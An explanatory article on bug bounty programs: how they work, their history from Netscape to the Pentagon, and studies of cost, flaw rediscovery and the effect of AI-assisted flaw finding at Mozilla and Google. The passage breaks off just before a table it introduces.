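# Bug bounty programs: what paying outsiders to find software flaws has achieved, and what it implies for AI models

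## How a bug bounty program works

A bug bounty program is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its software. The hunters, as they call themselves, have no contract or wage and earn money only when the program accepts a flaw they report. Companies, governments and volunteer projects all run these programs. Google paid more than 700 people a total of over $17 million in 2025, over 40 percent more than in 2024, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That year it also opened a separate program for its AI products.

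Bug bounty programs cover vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use to do something the owner did not permit, such as reading another person's mail.

### Why released software still has flaws

The University of Cambridge teaches its computing students that all significant software contains latent defects, which are bugs that nobody has yet discovered. Testing cannot remove them all, because a tester can try only some of what users and attackers will later do. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains an exception, which is that a tester can try every input to a function that accepts only a finite set. This is not possible for a web browser, which has to accept any page that anyone might write.

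More testing makes a product more reliable, but slowly. In a large system, the failure rate after *t* hours of testing is roughly *K/t*, where *K* is a constant, so halving the rate takes twice as much testing. Getting the rate down to one failure in 10,000 hours takes something like 10,000 hours of testing. A million people who each use the product for an hour a day will use it for ten million hours in ten days, far more than the testers did.

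The Berkman Klein Center's *Why Information Security is Hard* reproduces Ross Anderson's example of how an attacker can find a bug that a defender with far more testing time misses. Suppose a product has a million bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any given one. A part-time attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year should find about one bug a year. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000 bugs, which is 1 percent of the total, so the odds are about 99 to 1 that he has missed the attacker's bug.

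The example is pessimistic for defenders because it assumes every bug is equally hard to find. In real products some flaws are much easier to find than others, and hunters and attackers may both find those first. This overlap matters because paying hunters protects users only to the extent that hunters find flaws attackers would otherwise have used.

An organisation may offer bounties instead of hiring more testers because outsiders bring tools and habits that its own staff lack, and because it pays only those who succeed. When Google began paying for flaws in its browser in January 2010, it expected existing volunteers to continue regardless and hoped that money would attract new people, according to Chromium Blog's *Encouraging More Chromium Security Research* (2010). Six months later, Chromium Blog's *Celebrating Six Months of Chromium Security Rewards* (2010) reported that some participants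 had told the company the reward got them involved, but did not give their number. The offer stays open all year because developers keep adding code that earlier tests did not cover.

### One report from start to finish

In this invented example, a hunter named Dana wants to test a company's website. The company has copied the rules that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, set for its own websites in June 2026.

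Dana starts with the scope, the published list of systems and kinds of flaw for which the program accepts reports. It names the sites she may test and excludes some kinds of finding, including attacks that only overload a server, dumps of leaked passwords, and harmless oddities that people keep reporting. If the company provides a staging site (a working copy that no customers use), she must test there. She must also use her own accounts, make her best effort to leave other people's data alone, and avoid aggressive scanning that could slow the service.

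After some evenings of work, Dana notices that when a user changes the email address on an account, the browser sends the account's number with the request, and the site never checks whether that number belongs to the person making the request. She opens a second account of her own and changes its email address while logged in to the first. The change goes through, which proves the flaw, so she stops testing. An attacker could do the same to a stranger's account, then reset the password and take it over.

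Her report describes the flaw, gives the steps that reproduce it, and explains what an attacker could gain. The steps matter most, because Mozilla pays nothing for a flaw that its staff cannot reproduce from the report. Mozilla also asks hunters to leave out padding, which makes more work for the people who read the reports.

Next comes triage, which means checking whether a report is real, new, in scope and serious. Often an employee of HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs for others, reads the report first, repeats Dana's steps and searches earlier reports for the same flaw. Mozilla aims to respond within five business days and finish triage within ten. If someone else has already reported the flaw, Dana's report is a duplicate and usually earns nothing. Under the wider rules in Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program*, though, outsiders who report the same flaw within 48 hours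 of each other split the reward. For Firefox and its other applications, Mozilla generally pays nothing for a flaw its staff already know about, and it reserves seven days for its own automated tools to find the same bug. Mozilla says it aims to pay for flaws it would not have caught without the outsider.

Dana's flaw is new, so the program rates its severity, meaning how much harm an attacker could do with it. Mozilla uses four levels. Critical flaws put users or infrastructure in immediate danger, for instance by letting an attacker run programs on the company's servers. High-severity flaws, like Dana's, allow the targeted compromise of a small number of users. Medium flaws help an attacker who combines them with others, and some low ones earn only public thanks. A panel meets weekly to set the payments and aims to decide within 30 business days. Dana may appeal a report's status once,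 and only if she brings new information.

Engineers then fix the flaw, and how long they take depends on how severe and complicated it is. Dana must keep the flaw secret until they have had a reasonable chance to fix it. Once the company has fixed the flaw and paid her, it publishes the report. Mozilla publishes reports on the first and third Tuesdays of the month so that its triage staff can prepare for the rise in new reports that follows each batch.

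Triage staff can handle only so many reports. Mozilla stopped taking submissions to its website program on September 11, 2026, except for critical findings, and plans to reopen it in early 2027, according to Mozilla's *Web and Services Bug Bounty Program*.

### Disclosure programs, penetration tests and exploit buyers

Some organisations run a vulnerability disclosure program, which has every part of this process except the payment. They give outsiders a place to report flaws and promise to deal with them. A program can change from one kind to the other. Node.js, a volunteer project whose software runs JavaScript outside the browser, used to pay hunters from a pooled fund of donations. When the fund paused, Node.js had no budget of its own for rewards, so in 2026 it still accepts and triages reports but doesn't pay for them.

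In a penetration test, a client hires a firm to attack an agreed set of systems for an agreed period and fee. The client pays whether or not the testers find anything, and gets a known team and some assurance that the team has checked everything it was asked to check. A bounty program offers no such assurance, because hunters search where they like and an absence of reports may only mean that nobody looked.

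The US Department of Defense had used penetration tests for years before it launched "Hack the Pentagon", a bounty on some of its public websites, in April 2016. Hunters found 138 valid flaws that the earlier tests had missed, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, and the pilot cost $150,000, or less than $1,100 a flaw. The department estimated that a comparable audit by an outside firm would have cost over $1 million. That estimate is less certain, because nobody commissioned the audit and the department was sponsoring the bounty program itself. The finding about missed flaws is firmer, though we don't know how many of them a second penetration test would have found.

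Bounty programs pay for flaws so that they can be fixed, but a hunter can also sell a flaw to someone who wants to use it. Brokers, spyware companies and government agencies buy working attacks, sometimes for more than $1 million, and they need the flaws to stay secret and unfixed.

### Safe harbor

Dana's test would have looked much like an attack to anyone watching the server, and the law in many countries does not clearly distinguish the two. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and lets private parties sue. A safe harbor is an organisation's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems within stated rules.

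Mozilla added a safe harbor to its program in 2018. Mozilla's *Safe Harbor for Security Bug Bounty Participants* (2018) explained that the company first had to define the program's scope more exactly, because a promise to protect people who follow the rules is clear only if the rules are. Mozilla then promised not to sue anyone who made a good-faith effort to comply, and said it considered their research "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The promise binds only Mozilla, so if a hunter's test touches another company's service, that company may still sue. In that case, Mozilla offers only to state, publicly or in court, that it had authorised the work on its own systems.

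In May 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Finding flaws in order to extort a system's owner does not count as good faith. The policy does not affect civil lawsuits, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, so a hunter still needs the company's promise not to sue.

Fear of legal action keeps some researchers from reporting flaws. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) draws on the accounts of dozens of researchers in the United States and Britain, some of whom had abandoned projects or kept vulnerabilities to themselves. One was offered a large sum for a private stockpile of vulnerabilities and reported turning it down after some thought. Researchers most often named contract law as a risk, chiefly terms of service that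 forbid testing, which is why Mozilla's safe harbor also waives those terms. The study is qualitative, so it cannot show how common such cases are.

Legal protection for researchers is uneven elsewhere. Portugal now shields those who avoid causing harm and who, within ten days of the fix, delete any data they obtained, according to HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research*. Britain also plans a legal defence, but sources in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* expected it to cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, and only by British nationals with a professional accreditation that about 300 people hold. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, before confirming it, so Dana could not have written her report.

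### From Netscape to the Pentagon

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the day, announced its "Bugs Bounty" in October 1995 for the test version of Navigator 2.0. The company hoped to "harness the intelligence of all the people out there on the Internet", its spokeswoman said in the Associated Press article *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*. The first person to report a severe security bug would get $1,000, and finders of lesser bugs could win mugs and polo shirts. Netscape alone would decide what counted as severe. A post to the cypherpunks mailing list, *Bugs Bounty??* (1995), mocked that clause and calculated that the 50 mugs on offer together cost about as much as one Netscape share. The contest closed when the finished browser shipped.

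The Mozilla Foundation, which grew out of Netscape's code, began offering $500 for each critical flaw in August 2004. The software company Linspire, the entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth and public donations funded the rewards (Mozilla, *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities*, 2004). Google copied the $500 base reward in 2010, added $1,337 for especially severe or clever finds, and credited Mozilla with the idea. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, both founded in 2012, then ran bounties for organisations that could not run their own. In 2011, HackerOne's Dutch founders had looked for flaws in 100 well-known technology companies and found some in every one, but many of the companies ignored their warnings. By 2016 bounties were respectable enough that the Pentagon hired HackerOne to run a pilot program.

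### The hunter's gamble

A hunter who sits down to look for a flaw is placing a bet:

expected pay = *p* × *R* − *c* × *t*

Here *p* is the chance of being the first to report a valid flaw that is in scope, *R* is the reward for it, *t* is the number of hours the search takes, and *c* is the value of an hour of the hunter's time. If the flaw turns out to be a duplicate, the hunter earns nothing for the search.

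According to the Department of Defense, 1,410 people took part in the Pentagon's pilot and sent 1,189 reports, the first of them 13 minutes after the start. Of these reports, 138, or about 12 percent, were valid and unique. Hunters received roughly half of the $150,000, which comes to about $540 for each successful report and about $63 for each report of any kind. At that average, someone who valued their time at $30 an hour lost money on a report that took more than about two hours. These averages leave out the time spent by people who sent no reports, and only about 250 participants sent any. Skilled hunters do far better than the average, and beginners do worse.

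Rewards are also uneven. Wordfence (2025), which pays for reports of flaws in software for WordPress websites, awarded $27,737 in November 2025, an average of $175.55 per valid in-scope report. That implies about 158 reports, one of which earned $4,290, or 15 percent of the total.

An organisation can change almost every term in the formula. It sets *R*, which is zero for anything out of scope. A popular program lowers *p* for each hunter, because more people are racing for the same flaws. Easier searching lowers *t*, and AI tools have lowered it so abruptly that Google stopped taking product reports in its open-source program in October 2026 after a surge of automated ones (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some hunters also work for credit, for practice or out of a sense of duty, which the formula leaves out.

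The organisation has to ask how many of the rewarded flaws its own staff would have found soon anyway, and what each one costs once it adds the wages of the people who read the reports it doesn't pay for. It also has to ask what hunters are leaving alone because the reward is too small for the work or because the program's scope excludes it.

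## Chrome and Firefox: what outsiders found, and whether others would have found it

Google and Mozilla keep security reports about their browsers in databases and make them public after users have had time to update. Researchers can therefore look up which flaws the Chrome and Firefox bounties paid for, and often whether somebody else found the same flaw.

### What three years of rewards bought

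Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, found that over about three years Google paid roughly $580,000 in 501 rewards for flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid roughly $570,000 in 190 rewards for flaws in Firefox. The rewarded flaws made up 28 percent of those that Google patched and listed in its security advisories (public notices about fixed flaws) and 24 percent of Mozilla's. Staff and unpaid reporters found the rest.

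Some press reports, including SiliconANGLE's and SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*, gave Mozilla's total as 109 rewards. The correct number is probably 190, because Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 for each flaw and 190 rewards would match its $570,000 total.

A few people earned much of the money. The typical contributor to either program received one reward, but three of Chrome's 82 contributors earned more than $80,000 each and five others more than $20,000 each (Greenberg, 2013, *Vulnerability rewards programs provide economic incentive*). Those eight earned at least $340,000, nearly 60 percent of what Google paid. One of Firefox's 70 contributors earned more than $141,000, or at least 47 of the 190 rewards at $3,000 each. Google and Mozilla also recruited through the programs, each hiring at least three regular contributors.

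### The cost of a program and the cost of an engineer

Finifter and colleagues concluded that both programs compared well with hiring, and SecurityWeek reproduces their calculation. Chrome's program cost an average of $485 a day and Firefox's cost $658. A developer on a browser security team cost about $500 a day, assuming a $100,000 salary and 50% overhead, so each program cost about as much as one developer.

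The figure of $500 a day for a developer is a little high, because it spreads $150,000 a year over 300 days, while a bounty program runs for 365. Comparing whole years is safer. Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* puts the yearly cost at $177,025 for Chrome's program and $240,170 for Firefox's, or about 1.2 and 1.6 developers. The Firefox figure may also be too high, because $570,000 over three years is only about $520 a day, or 1.3 developers.

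Walshe and Simpson estimated that the two programs cost as much as three or four engineers. They used $65,133 as the cost of hiring an average software engineer in London in 2019 and paying them for a year. A browser security specialist in North America costs much more than that, so the lower estimates are the better guide.

Google paid about $400,000 in 371 rewards for flaws in Chrome's stable releases, the versions that ordinary users run, or about $1,080 each. Its most prolific internal researcher found 263 flaws. Chrome's program paid $580,000 in total, at $485 a day, which covers about three and a quarter years. If the researcher found the 263 flaws over the same length of time and cost Google $150,000 a year, each flaw cost about $1,850.

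This comparison uses Google's best flaw finder, and an ordinary hire would probably have found far fewer flaws. But staff researchers also do other useful work, such as reviewing designs and helping to fix what they find. SiliconANGLE reported that bounties could be 100 times as cost-effective as hiring. With rewards at $1,080 a flaw, that would be true only if the researcher hired found four or five flaws in the whole period.

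These figures leave out the cost of the staff who read the reports. Jeremiah Grossman, who co-founded a company that looks for flaws in websites, told Greenberg that the cost of managing a program was one of its downsides. A rough estimate shows how much this could matter. An engineer who costs $150,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $75 an hour. In the Pentagon's pilot, about 12 percent of reports were valid and new, so staff read between eight and nine reports for every one that earned a reward. If Google's staff had faced the same ratio and spent an hour on each report, triage would have added about $650 to the cost of each flaw, bringing it to about $1,720. At two hours a report, each flaw would have cost about $2,370, more than one found by Google's best researcher. Google's real ratio may have been better than the Pentagon's, since browser flaws are hard for beginners to look for.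 The cost of fixing a flaw doesn't affect the comparison, because Google pays it whoever finds the flaw.

### Google's sliding scale and Mozilla's flat rate

Google paid $500 or $1,000 for most Chrome flaws and as much as $10,000 for a few, averaging about $1,160. Google explained in Chromium Blog (2012) that the largest sums could go to one impressive report or to a long run of good ones, and that flaws in other companies' graphics drivers, for example, might impress its panel. Mozilla paid $3,000 for each flaw. For about the same money, Google rewarded 2.6 times as many flaws as Mozilla.

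It is hard to say how much of the difference the reward scale explains. It does not seem to have attracted many more people, since Chrome had 82 contributors and Firefox 70, but Chrome's contributors averaged six rewards each and Firefox's fewer than three. Paying for small finds could explain that pattern, because it gives a hunter who comes across a $500 flaw a reason to write it up. A large top prize could also explain it, by keeping skilled hunters looking.

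But Firefox also had far more critical flaws than Chrome, which Finifter and colleagues attributed to architecture. Chrome gave few privileges to the code that handles web pages, so a flaw there let an attacker do less. Google may have been able to pay less for a typical flaw because it was less dangerous. Google's 2024 increase in rewards is a better test of the effect of price, because the software and the program stayed the same.

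### Why a count of flaws does not measure benefit

A count of reported flaws doesn't measure how much each report helped. If a Google engineer would have found the flaw a week later, Google has paid for a week's head start. If an attacker would have found it the next day, the report may have protected a great many people.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) points out that a report can also be worth little if no attacker would ever have found the flaw, or if the company would have replaced the faulty code before anyone found it. The value of a report depends on how serious the flaw is and on the chance that an attacker would have used it before someone well-meaning reported it.

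Some security researchers went further and argued that looking for flaws could do harm. Attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, and some users are slow to install the patch. If nobody else would have found the flaw, the patch has created a danger that did not exist before. Eric Rescorla made a case of this kind in 2005. The argument holds only if two people seldom find the same flaw. Bruce Schneier guessed in 2014 that when one person finds a flaw, another often soon will or recently has.

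For years there was little evidence on whether others would have found the same flaws. Andy Ozment counted 14 rediscoveries in Microsoft's security bulletins, or 7.69 percent of the flaws listed there. Finifter and colleagues put the rate at 4.6 percent for Chromium, the open-source project that supplies most of Chrome's code. Both samples were small.

### How often two people find the same flaw

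Researchers cannot watch attackers search, so they count how often two people independently report the same flaw. If a second hunter can find a flaw within a few weeks, an attacker probably could too.

Atefi and colleagues collected 25,358 valid security reports about Chromium, dated from September 2008 to September 2022, and 6,066 about Firefox, dated from January 2012 to September 2022. Triage staff link each duplicate to an earlier report, and the researchers followed these links back to the original. They counted duplicates as rediscoveries, excluding cases where one person had reported the same flaw twice.

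They separated stable releases from development releases, which mostly testers and hunters use.

| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws that someone rediscovered | 8.63% | 4.26% | 9.27% | 12.37% |
| Outsiders who reported flaws | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Mean days from first report to patch | 80.73 | 12.35 | 73.62 | 103.36 |

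Flaws in Chromium's development releases seem to have been easier to find than those in its stable releases, even though hunters rediscovered twice as large a share of the stable flaws. In the stable releases, 6.5 times as many outsiders reported flaws, and each flaw stayed open 6.5 times as long on average. Multiplying the two gives about 43 times as much opportunity for rediscovery, but the rate only doubled. By this crude measure, a flaw in a development release was about 20 times as easy to find as one in a stable release. The same calculation for Firefox gives a factor of only 1.4. Both factors are unreliable because a few very slow patches pull up the averages, but both suggest that flaws in development releases were easier to find. Atefi and colleagues conclude that testers and hunters find many of the easy flaws before a version reaches ordinary users, and that the flaws left in it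 are harder to find.

They suggest that programs should pay hunters to spend more time on development releases. Dino Dai Zovi, a researcher who had campaigned for companies to pay for bug reports, advised them in 2013 to have professionals review most products before shipping and to offer bounties afterwards. The browser data suggest that outsiders are also useful before shipping, at least for software whose unfinished versions are public.

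Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs*, had earlier studied Chromium alone and found that hunters or staff rediscovered around 10 percent of flaws. They also worked out when this happens. The chance that someone rediscovers a flaw on day *t* after the first report, if no patch has come out by then, is roughly

2.03 × *t*^(−1.058) percent

The chance of rediscovery is about 2 percent on the first day, 0.18 percent on the tenth and 0.016 percent on the hundredth. Over 55 days it adds up to about 8.5 percent, with two-thirds of that in the first ten days. Google took 55 days to release half of its patches, although it had written half of them within eight. Most of the risk of rediscovery had therefore passed by the time a typical patch reached users.

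The rate falls quickly even if the calculation ignores patching, so patching isn't the only cause. Atefi and colleagues think only a limited pool of flaws is quick to find, and that others can stay hidden for a long time. Flaws may also be easiest to find soon after a developer introduces them. The researchers considered whether hunters were holding back flaws found in development releases to earn more for them in stable ones, but neither company's published rewards gave them a reason to.

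The 10 percent figure may be too low. Chromium's staff had closed 6,130 of the 2021 study's 17,826 original reports as "WontFix", a label they use when they cannot reproduce a problem or the software is working as intended. The researchers counted them all as valid because staff had paid rewards for ten of them. If most of the others did not describe real flaws, the true rate could be as high as 15 percent.

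Duplicates are also an imperfect measure of how often attackers would find the same flaws. Hunters may not report a flaw if they suspect someone else already has, and attackers may be better funded than hunters or look in different places. Duplicates fell from 22 percent of Firefox's security reports in 2012 to 9 percent in 2021. Outsiders' reports fell by more than half over the same years, so the lower duplicate rate may only mean that fewer people were looking.

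### What staff, hunters and attackers each find

The two studies found that outsiders and staff tend to find different kinds of flaws, which suggests that a company could not simply replace a bounty by hiring. In stable releases of Chromium, memory buffer errors made up 43 percent of the flaws that Google's staff found by hand, 30 percent of those its automated tools found, and 22 percent of those outsiders found. In these errors, a program reads or writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Outsiders reported more flaws in the user interface, such as the parts of the browser that show users which site they are on and what they have agreed to. The flaw they reported most often in Chromium was the expired pointer, in which a program goes on using memory after giving it up.

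In Firefox, memory buffer errors were the most common kind of flaw for both staff and outsiders. Staff found most in the part of the JavaScript engine that turns a page's scripts into fast machine code, while outsiders found most in the code that handles the structure of web pages.

The studies disagree about severity. In 2021, Sivagnanam and colleagues found that outsiders reported a smaller share of high and critical flaws than staff who searched by hand. Their result leaves out the 49 percent of outsiders' reports that had no severity rating. Atefi and colleagues, who used a later dataset and counted staff and their tools together, found outsiders ahead among critical flaws.

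Attackers matter most, but there is much less data on them. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. All of the Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 79 percent of those that outsiders reported. In Firefox, 89 percent of the flaws attackers used affected stable releases, compared with 58 percent of those outsiders reported. The flaws attackers used were also more serious. In Firefox, 62.5 percent of them were critical, compared with 25.8 percent of those outsiders reported. The Firefox component that attackers exploited most often, XPConnect, rarely came up in outsiders' reports.

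With so few cases, these results could easily shift. Sivagnanam and colleagues had searched Chromium's records for phrases such as "zero day" and found 170 exploited flaws. In that larger set, the flaws attackers found were no more severe than those other people found. Both studies found that attackers concentrate on stable releases, which their victims use. Bounty programs can also help browser makers learn about attacks, since outsiders had reported 92 of the 170 exploited flaws.

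### A race between attackers, staff and outsiders

A simple model connects rediscovery with the value of a bounty. Take one flaw in a released browser, and let attackers, staff and outside hunters find it at yearly rates *a*, *i* and *o*. A rate of 0.1 means that on any given day attackers have a chance of 0.1/365 of finding it. If the rates are constant and the searches are independent, then the chance that attackers find the flaw first is their share of the total rate:

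without a bounty: *a* / (*a* + *i*)

with a bounty: *a* / (*a* + *i* + *o*)

This is because, on the day somebody finds the flaw, the chance that the finder is an attacker is *a*/365 divided by (*a* + *i* + *o*)/365, and the 365s cancel.

Suppose *a* is 0.1, *i* is 0.3 and *o* is 0.2. The probability that attackers find the flaw first is then 0.1/0.4, or 25 percent, without a bounty and 0.1/0.6, or about 17 percent, with one.

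By the same numbers, outsiders are the first to find a third of flaws (0.2/0.6). If they hadn't looked, attackers would have found a quarter of those flaws first, and staff the rest. So one outside report in four keeps a flaw from attackers, and the other three save staff some work later. At Chrome's average reward of about $1,160, an organisation would pay about $4,600 for each flaw it kept from attackers, and at Mozilla's $3,000 it would pay $12,000. Either price is low for a flaw that could expose millions of people.

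The rates are invented. Nobody has measured *a*, because attackers don't publish what they find.

### Where the model breaks down

A single set of discovery rates cannot describe every flaw. Google reported in 2026 that one flaw had survived in Chrome's code for more than 13 years. If every flaw had a total discovery rate of 0.6 a year, the chance of a given flaw lasting that long would be about 1 in 2,400. Some flaws are far harder to find than others, as the rediscovery studies also suggest, and one that a hunter finds easily may be nearly impossible for staff to spot.

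This difference can make a bounty worth much more than the averages imply. Suppose that staff find half of all flaws at a rate of 0.6 and never find the other half, so their average is still 0.3. Attackers and outsiders keep their rates of 0.1 and 0.2. Without a bounty, attackers are first to find 14 percent of the flaws that staff can find and eventually all of the rest, or 57 percent overall. With a bounty, the overall figure falls to 22 percent. That is a gain of 35 percentage points, compared with 8 if staff found every flaw at a rate of 0.3. The evidence that outsiders report different kinds of flaws is therefore better support for bounties than the number of rewards. The example exaggerates the gain, because attackers working at a rate of 0.1 take ten years on average to find a flaw, and by then the company may have replaced the code.

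In the model, the race also ends when someone first finds the flaw, but in practice users are safe only after the company has written a patch and they have installed it. Attackers can also read patches to learn about the flaws they fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave a freely downloadable AI model the security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and the model could produce working attacks on recent Firefox releases with about $1,000 of computing. Rescorla's worry is therefore more serious than it was in 2005, but the obvious answer is to ship patches faster, and Mozilla moved Firefox to a quicker release cycle in September 2026.

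The rates also affect one another. Some outsiders would report flaws without being paid, so the program deserves credit only for the increase in *o*. Staff who read reports have less time to look for flaws themselves. If triage cut the staff's rate from 0.3 to 0.1 in the first example, the bounty would achieve nothing, because the total would be back at 0.4. And if the program persuades someone to report a flaw instead of selling it to a broker, it lowers *a* as well as raising *o*.

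### When staff search with AI

Mozilla's staff found flaws much faster in 2026. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 in each month of 2025. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 in one round of searching, and outsiders reported 41. Mozilla's staff found the other 111, about a third of them with the same model, a third with other AI models and a third with older methods such as fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of odd input until it crashes.

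Earlier AI models had produced too many false alarms to be useful. That changed when Mozilla's engineers put newer models inside a program that makes them confirm each suspected flaw by writing and running a test. Many copies worked in parallel, each on one file of Firefox's code. The engineers then removed duplicates, triaged the rest and wrote the fixes, with more than 100 people contributing code. One of the flaws was 15 years old and another was 20.

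Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It bases a high rating on how the browser crashes, and generally doesn't check whether an attacker could exploit the flaw in practice. An attacker would usually need to combine several such flaws to take over Firefox. The search must have prevented far fewer than 271 attacks, but nobody knows how many.

Google has made similar changes. In early 2026, its security team built a system around its Gemini models to search all of Chrome's code, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). The system found the 13-year-old flaw, which could have helped an attacker read files on a user's computer.

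Outsiders reported about 10 percent of the flaws Firefox fixed in April, against the 24 percent that Finifter and colleagues attributed to paid reports. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because they depend on what a company chooses to publish. The advisories for Firefox 150, for example, grouped 316 flaws found by staff under just three CVE identifiers, the industry's catalogue numbers for known flaws. Mozilla has since begun to publish a separate advisory for each flaw, and Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that the number of CVEs is not a reliable measure of security, since companies don't have to list flaws they find themselves. Firefox still fixed more flaws reported by outsiders in April (41) than it fixed from all sources in a normal month of 2025.

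The race model shows how a faster staff search affects the value of those reports. Each rate that rises in the table is three times its value in the first example.

| Who gets faster | Attackers first, without a bounty | Attackers first, with a bounty | Outside reports that beat an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25% | 17% | 25% |
| Staff | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| Staff and attackers | 25% | 21% | 25% |
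| Staff, attackers and outsiders | 25% | 17% | 25% |

If only staff get faster at finding flaws, users are much safer and an outside report is worth less than half as much as before. If attackers speed up equally, the report keeps its original value. If outsiders do too, each group's odds of finding a flaw first return to what they were, and flaws are found sooner.

Mozilla's April results look most like the second row. Mozilla was able to try Claude Mythos Preview, while many attackers presumably had only the models on public sale. Such a lead lasts only until models of similar ability are widely available. The rate at which outsiders find flaws has also risen. In November 2026, after Mozilla's staff had been searching with AI for months, OpenAI reported 81 more previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities,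 OpenAI Says* (2026).

The April figure also partly reflects a backlog of flaws that had built up over two decades, and staff can find each one only once. The remaining flaws will be the ones their tools are bad at finding. Hunters who run the same AI model over the same code will mostly report flaws that staff are about to find, but a hunter who works differently may find one that staff would have missed for years. So the average outside report could lose value while the best ones become more valuable.

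Outside reports have also helped Mozilla's staff in ways that the model leaves out. Before Mozilla built its own system, it fixed 22 flaws that Anthropic had found with AI (Axios, *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026). Mozilla's staff then started their own search, so the outside reports raised *i* as well as *o*. In earlier years, several researchers had reported clever ways out of the sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox runs web pages, that all relied on the same weakness. Mozilla removed the weakness by changing the browser's design instead of fixing each case. In the logs of the 2026 search, its engineers saw the AI models try that route many times and fail.

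The browser makers have begun to pay according to what their own tools can find. Mozilla, for example, gives its own tools a seven-day head start. Google cut its Chrome rewards in May 2026 and raised some again in October. The base reward for memory corruption rose fourfold to $2,000, and flaws with a high impact can now earn up to $20,000 (Gangwar, 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*). The new rates favour complex memory flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*). That same month Google paid a record $250,000 to the security company XBOW, whose researchers had used an OpenAI model to build, in six days, an attack that got through all of Chrome's defences (Cubbins, 2026, *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*). By then Google had been searching the code with its own AI for months.

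## HackerOne: why hunters leave old programs for new ones

Google and Mozilla attract hunters because millions of people use their software. Most organisations have to look for hunters, and many do so through a platform such as HackerOne. HackerOne is the largest of these platforms and lists hundreds of programs, so researchers can use its records to see which programs hunters choose.

### What a platform sells

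According to *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022), a platform mainly supplies information. An organisation that gets a report from a stranger doesn't know whether the stranger is competent, and the stranger doesn't know whether the organisation will pay. On HackerOne, a program's public page gives its scope, usual response time and bounty sizes, and a hunter's public page gives a reputation score based on valid reports. HackerOne also provides a standard way of filing reports, mediates disputes, and hires out staff to do triage.

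Organisations that have just joined HackerOne use published reports to advertise themselves. Wachs found that organisations were about 2 percentage points more likely to publish a report if it was among the first tenth they received. That is a large difference, because organisations published only 9 percent of reports overall.

A public program takes reports from anyone, while a private one takes them only from hunters it has invited, often because of their reputation. Public programs attract 3.5 times as many hunters on average but about ten times as many invalid reports, according to *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021), so each hunter sends about three times as many invalid reports. Most organisations start with a private program and open it to the public if they are satisfied. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private program in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports,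 according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026).

A small group of hunters reports most of the vulnerabilities on HackerOne. The platform had more than 200,000 registered hunters in 2019, but Walshe and Simpson found that the top 100 had sent 40,690 of the roughly 72,000 vulnerabilities reported there. The top five had sent almost 10 percent.

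Payments are also concentrated in a small share of programs, by HackerOne's own figures. Its *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025* (2025) gives a total of $81 million for the year across 1,950 programs. The average active program paid almost $42,000, but the 100 largest paid $51 million of the total (SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase*), which leaves an average of about $16,000 for each of the others. For the following year, July 2025 to June 2026, HackerOne (2026) gives $89.1 million and 92,194 valid reports, or about $970 a report.

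### Why the next find is worth less

Maillart, Zhao, Grossklags and Chuang studied the rewards that 35 public HackerOne programs had paid by February 2016. In Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, they begin with a simple model of one hunter in one program. The hunter's chance of making a second find is a fixed fraction of the chance of making the first, the chance of a third is the same fraction of the chance of a second, and so on. Later finds tend to pay more. Whether it makes sense to carry on depends on which changes faster, the chance or the pay:

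*U*ₖ = *P*ₖ × *R*ₖ

Here *k* is the number of finds, *P*ₖ is the chance of reaching *k* finds, *R*ₖ is the hunter's total pay by then, and *U*ₖ is the expected payoff.

In the data, the chance within a single program falls as *k*^(−1.85) and total pay rises as *k*^1.40, so the expected payoff falls as *k*^(−0.45). For a hunter who works across all the programs, the chance falls only as *k*^(−1.05) and total pay rises as *k*^1.24, so the expected payoff rises as *k*^0.19. The table applies these exponents, with the first find set to 1.

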